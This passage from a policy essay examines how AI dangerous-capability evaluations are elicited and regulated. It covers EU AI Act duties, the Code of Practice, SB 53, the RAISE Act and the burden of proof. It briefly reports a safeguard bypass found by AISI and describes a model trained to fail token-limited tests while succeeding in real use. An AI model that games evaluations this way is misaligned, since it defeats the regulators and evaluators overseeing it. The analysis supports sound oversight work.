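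There is a good case for developers giving auditors guidance on testing their models. A poor harness can hide an ability, so guidance prevents some false reassurance. It also tends to raise scores on dangerous capabilities, which can make a release harder to justify, so a developer that wanted a comforting result would do better to withhold its best techniques. A baseline is also only a minimum, and auditors who use a developer's tools and test questions can still get results that are bad for the developer. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, it used OpenAI's Codex to build its own attack harness and found a single method that bypassed the model's safeguards on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

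The argument against relying on a developer's guidance is that the evaluator inherits its omissions. If the developer leaves out its best technique, deliberately or not, the outside evaluator publishes the resulting low score under its own name. In METR's comparison, Codex was not clearly the best harness even for OpenAI's own GPT-5. OpenAI also suggests Codex as a common harness for comparing coding agents from different developers. That choice could favour models trained to work with Codex, and the suggestion helps promote an OpenAI product.

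Suppose the developer's setup reveals a dangerous ability 80% of the time and the evaluator's own setup reveals it 50% of the time. An evaluator who only copies the developer's setup finds the ability 80% of the time, but only in cases the developer could find alone. An evaluator who refuses all guidance is more independent but finds it only 50% of the time. Running both setups raises the detection rate to 90% if their failures are unrelated (1 − 0.2 × 0.5), and to somewhat less if they tend to miss the same cases.

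It is better for an evaluator to test a model with both its own setup and the developer's. The evaluator could finalize and run its own setup before reading the developer's elicitation guidance, then run the developer's setup and publish both scores. If the guidance raises the score a lot, the evaluator's own elicitation was weak, which also casts doubt on its results for other models. If the evaluator's setup scores higher, the developer's own tests have probably understated the risk. OpenAI already recommends that reports on maximum capability include the elicitation guidance, so publishing it should not be controversial unless it contains sensitive details. The main drawback is the extra time, which evaluators seldom have.

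The argument that guidance works against the developer's interest does not apply to tests of deception or sabotage, where advice on creating "realistic" conditions could just as easily lower an alarming score. OpenAI states that its recommendations do not settle how to test for misalignment. Evaluators should be more cautious about accepting a developer's settings for such tests.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

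Much of what an evaluator learns comes from talking to the developer's staff. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth during the Hugging Face investigation, partly to understand how the company had put together the data.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company said it fired him over how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term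 corporate interests.

OpenAI disputes this. It said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The accounts also partly overlap, because an employee could break a confidentiality rule while doing a job that involves talking to an evaluator. A company that gives outsiders deep access needs such rules. But the researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably tell an evaluator less. Audit contracts could reduce this uncertainty by listing in advance what staff may discuss with the evaluator and naming someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases. A company that alleged a breach could then point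 to the term the employee had broken.

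## What laws and standards ask of these measurements

A law can bind companies that have not signed an audit contract. It can specify how to measure, require state-of-the-art methods, or require only that the developer disclose what it did. None of the main EU and US laws on advanced AI specifies settings such as a token budget or a sampler's step size.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A high-risk system serves a sensitive purpose, such as screening job applicants, or performs a safety function in a product such as a medical device. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks.

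Providers of high-risk systems must prepare the technical documentation listed in Annex IV of the EU AI Act. The passages most relevant to interpretability, which Mahale quotes, require the provider to describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and to assess the technical measures that help people interpret the outputs. Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

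These duties require providers to document and explain their systems, but they don't prescribe a method. A provider could describe a system's general logic in ordinary design documents that cover what data the system uses, what it predicts and how its score leads to a decision. The provider would need a circuit only if it claimed to know which internal parts produced the behaviour. The instability that Mahale measured is therefore a problem for companies that choose to file such a claim, and other companies can comply with Annex IV without one.

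The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the documentation duty in July 2026. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Many of the technical standards that providers are supposed to follow are still unfinished.

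The delay covers only Chapter III of the Act, which contains the documentation duty. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which is part of Chapter IX, so it may already formally apply. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also in Chapter III, and it is unclear how anyone could use the right before those rules take effect.

### The most capable general-purpose models

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) points out that the 2026 amendments did not delay them. The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The main rule on measurement is in *Article 55* (Future of Life Institute's copy), which requires providers to evaluate such models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting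 the state of the art". Being standardised can conflict with being state of the art, because a protocol becomes standard only after people have agreed on it, and by then somebody may have found a better way to elicit the model's abilities.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have signed it. It defines best practice as the methods that providers accept as best, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. The Code requires elicitation to be at least state of the art. If every developer stopped its tests at 1 million tokens, that limit could become best practice without meeting this requirement.

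The Code lists ways to reduce under-elicitation, including more computation, better harnesses and tools, fine-tuning and prompt engineering, but it sets no values for them. At a minimum, developers must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model and test it in conditions similar to its expected use. A company that plans to sell a model as part of a coding agent therefore has to test it with comparable tools.

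The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible, but only in the easiest sense, that a rerun with the same data, code and conditions gives consistent results. To show internal validity, a developer might repeat evaluations under different conditions and vary parts of them, such as the strength of the prompts. The Code gives this only as an example, and it does not limit how much the results may vary.

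The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, sets further duties. Developers must include a safety margin for under-elicitation when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, though the Code does not fix the margin's size. By the time of release, they must normally give the Commission's AI Office a report with all relevant evaluation results, an explanation of how they elicited and scored the model, and a comparison of scores across settings. They must also update the report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gets more inference compute. The public may see only a summary.

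The report has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 13% of the transcripts showed a broken tool, five samples would include at least one such transcript about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should do so routinely for agent tests.

Developers must also hire qualified independent evaluators, but models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one are exempt. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. A developer that tests the new model with a poor harness could meet this condition and avoid the outside test most likely to reveal the mistake. The Code reduces this risk by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks, a margin for measurement error, and no other reason to expect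 more risk. Even so, the AI Office should check that the developer tested both models with equal effort.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

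The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and its internal state while it runs, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to disable logging that would reveal what the testers did. An expert with this access could rerun a developer's LLC sampler with a different step size, or train a new probe on a closed model, without relying on the developer's goodwill.

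When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Many people who know how to test frontier models learned by working with developers, so a strict reading would exclude some of the most competent candidates. The regulation does not prohibit contracts with providers, so the Commission can weigh skill against independence.

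The AI Office intends to start with technical discussions about compliance, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026). If these fail, it can require measures to reduce the risk, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, and is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

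Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, according to the marked-up copy of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most dangerous-capability tests are done in that period. Once a model is on the market, the Commission can ask whether the provider evaluated it properly, but the Commission's power over a model still in testing is debatable.

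### State laws and federal guidance in the US

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, relies on disclosure, an approach that a California State Assembly analysis (2025) calls "very light-touch". Developers that use enough computing power and have annual revenues above $500 million must publish a safety framework. It must explain how the company uses national and international standards and how it defines thresholds for catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Before releasing a model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any third-party evaluators (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

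A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A violation is harder to prove when a company promises to test "as appropriate" than when it promises runs of 50 million tokens, so the law may give companies a reason to stay vague. The frameworks are already vague about how much risk a company would accept, and all 12 in the study scored below 25% for how well they defined it. Disclosure still has some value, since critics can compare companies' reports and ask why one tested less thoroughly than another.

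New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. At the federal level, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) offer guidance, and they test models under voluntary agreements. NIST's work on benchmark evaluations is not binding, but it may help developers and evaluators agree on common practices.

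| Rules | Status | Approach to measurement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, documentation of high-risk systems | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Disclosure, though technical standards may later fix methods |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Apply since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | State of the art, with detailed reports to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | Disclosure of the company's own rules and a summary of results |
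| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Mainly disclosure |
| NIST and CAISI guidance | Voluntary | Recommended practices |

### One filing under different rules

Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it solves at least 20% of 100 hacking tasks. The model solves 12% with a budget of 2 million tokens per task and 31% with 50 million. The score rises by about 4.1 percentage points with each doubling of the budget.

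| Tokens per task | Tasks solved | Below the 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 12% | Yes |
| 5 million | 17% | Yes |
| 10 million | 22% | No |
| 20 million | 26% | No |
| 50 million | 31% | No |

All five scores are correct, and whether the model passes depends on what the regulator asks for.

Suppose a regulator fixes the test procedure, specifying a harness and a budget of 2 million tokens, and a model passes. The developer cannot search for settings that make the model look safer, and anyone can compare the score with those of other models. But the regulator now chooses the settings instead of the operator, and the model would have failed with a budget of 50 million tokens.

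The choice also goes out of date. If the price of tokens halves every year, an attacker who can afford 2 million tokens today will be able to afford 8 million in two years, enough for this model to reach 20%. The Code's chairs, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's site, suggested reviewing its safety chapter every two years. A developer could also exploit a fixed budget, for instance by training the model to work in long steps, so that it runs out of tokens during the test but still succeeds in ordinary use. Revising the budget often would make this harder, but it would also make new scores harder to compare with old ones.

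A rule like the Code's imposes a duty of best effort, which requires the developer to elicit the model at least as well as a realistic attacker could. In AISI's tests, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, which many criminals could afford. The result at 2 million tokens would therefore be hard to defend, and the filing should fail. The regulator would not need to amend the rule when a better harness appeared.

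The developer makes the first judgement, however. It might argue that its risk scenario concerns amateurs who would give up after a few million tokens, and the AI Office would need its own experts to show otherwise. A developer that never ran the longer test would also have no bad result to report. It would breach its duty to elicit the model properly, but somebody else would have to run the longer test to find out how much the short one had missed.

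Under a required range, the regulator lists the five budgets and passes the model only if at least 80% of the results are below the threshold. This is the same share as the loosest tolerance in Mahale's filability criterion. Only two of the five results (40%) are below the threshold, so the filing fails.

The result of such a rule depends on who writes the list. If the developer added ten budgets below 2 million tokens, 12 of 15 results would be below the threshold and the same model would pass at exactly 80%. Counting specifications makes sense for circuits, where nobody knows which setting is right. For a capability curve, the highest score at any budget a realistic attacker could use would be a better measure, because adding small budgets would not change it.

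A regulator would need different rules for other measurements. It could require that an LLC trend hold across every sampler setting that passes the usual checks, and that a deception probe's results be reported separately for each definition of deception. Writing these rules takes more expertise than prescribing a single setting.

A safety margin also changes the result. If the regulator required a five-point margin below the threshold, the limit would be 15%, and the model would reach it at about 3.3 million tokens instead of just under 8 million. The Code requires a margin but lets the developer choose and justify its size. Under a law that requires only disclosure, the developer could publish the 12% result. Whether it had broken its framework might depend on whether the framework named a budget.

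The best rule for capability tests would probably combine a fixed budget for comparing models with a required range of budgets for deciding whether to release them. The range would extend to the budgets available to realistic attackers. The duty of best effort would still apply to prompts, tools and harnesses, which change too quickly for a regulator to specify. The Code already contains much of this, but it lacks a list of settings and a limit on how much the results may vary. The AI Office could supply both in guidance.

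### Accreditation

The EU has no accreditation scheme for evaluators of general-purpose models. The Code gives examples of suitable qualifications for evaluation team members: a relevant PhD, publications or equivalent experience; a published evaluation method of their own; or three years' work in a relevant field. These are reasonable signs of knowledge, but they don't show that someone can get the best performance out of a model. A virologist can judge whether a model's advice on a virus is correct without knowing how to repair a harness. The Code asks for teams that combine subject knowledge with technical skill, but only something like a proficiency test would directly measure how well they can draw out a model's abilities.

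External evaluators must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. An evaluator that earns half its income from one developer would seem to fail this test, but the Code sets no limit, so it is less clear whether one that earns 10% would. The developer chooses the evaluator and must explain the choice to the AI Office. If the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, it can continue without one but must take the extra uncertainty into account. This exception is necessary while evaluators are scarce, but it also means a developer benefits if its search fails.

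Evaluators have started to write their own standards. Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations, including sufficient technical access. These conditions help a skilled evaluator do the work properly but, like Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, don't make up for a lack of skill.

The arrangement for high-risk systems is more formal. National authorities designate organisations called "notified bodies" to test, certify and inspect systems for which the AI Act requires outside assessment. According to White & Case, the 2026 amendments let some bodies already designated under other product laws assess high-risk AI systems for a transitional period before they are formally designated under the Act. This should reduce the shortage of assessors, but experience with medical devices or lifts does not guarantee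 competence with AI.

The Commission can also set a standard of competence by keeping a standing list of independent experts and deciding the criteria for joining it. If those criteria included good results on models with planted answers, the list could become a form of accreditation. If the Commission also published the list, developers could choose their own evaluators from it.

### The burden of proof

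Suppose the developer's evaluator reports the 12% score, while an expert appointed by the Commission reports 31%. Both are competent and describe their settings accurately.

The Code requires the developer to justify in detail, before release, why the risk is acceptable. But to impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If many experts would have defended a budget of 2 million tokens, the developer has a good answer to a charge of negligence, even if the budget proved too small.

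The developer has no such defence if it ran the test at 50 million tokens and left out the result when the Commission formally asked for it. The Commission can fine a developer separately for supplying incomplete or misleading information, and can prove that violation without settling which token budget was right. Disclosure duties are therefore likely to be easier to enforce than the duty to elicit a model's capabilities well.

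The Commission needs less evidence to act in an emergency. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence appears on first examination to show an infringement. The expert's 31% might be enough for such a finding while the dispute continued.

Technical standards could shift the burden back towards the Commission. Under Article 55, a provider that follows a European harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. If such a standard fixed the budget at 2 million tokens, the developer in this example would start with that presumption in its favour. This is another reason to be careful about writing a single setting into a standard.

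The burden of proof should also depend on the type of measurement. In a capability test, the expert can produce transcripts of the successful attacks. If the transcripts are genuine, the model has the ability, and the developer should have to show that realistic attackers lack the resources to use it. With circuits, neither side may be able to prove the other wrong, so the burden should fall on whoever relies on the measurement. A developer could not use a circuit as evidence that its model is honest if an equally good circuit suggested otherwise, and the Commission could not base a fine on a circuit that the developer's expert could replace with an equally good one.

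Some disagreements will come from simple errors, like the answer-extraction faults that three government institutes found by sharing code and logs. The European Commission's implementing regulation allows a limited exchange of this kind. After the preliminary findings, outside technical experts working for the developer can examine documents in the Commission's file, except its internal documents, under confidentiality rules. If the file includes the harness and transcripts behind the 31% result, these experts could check whether it came from better elicitation or a scoring fault.
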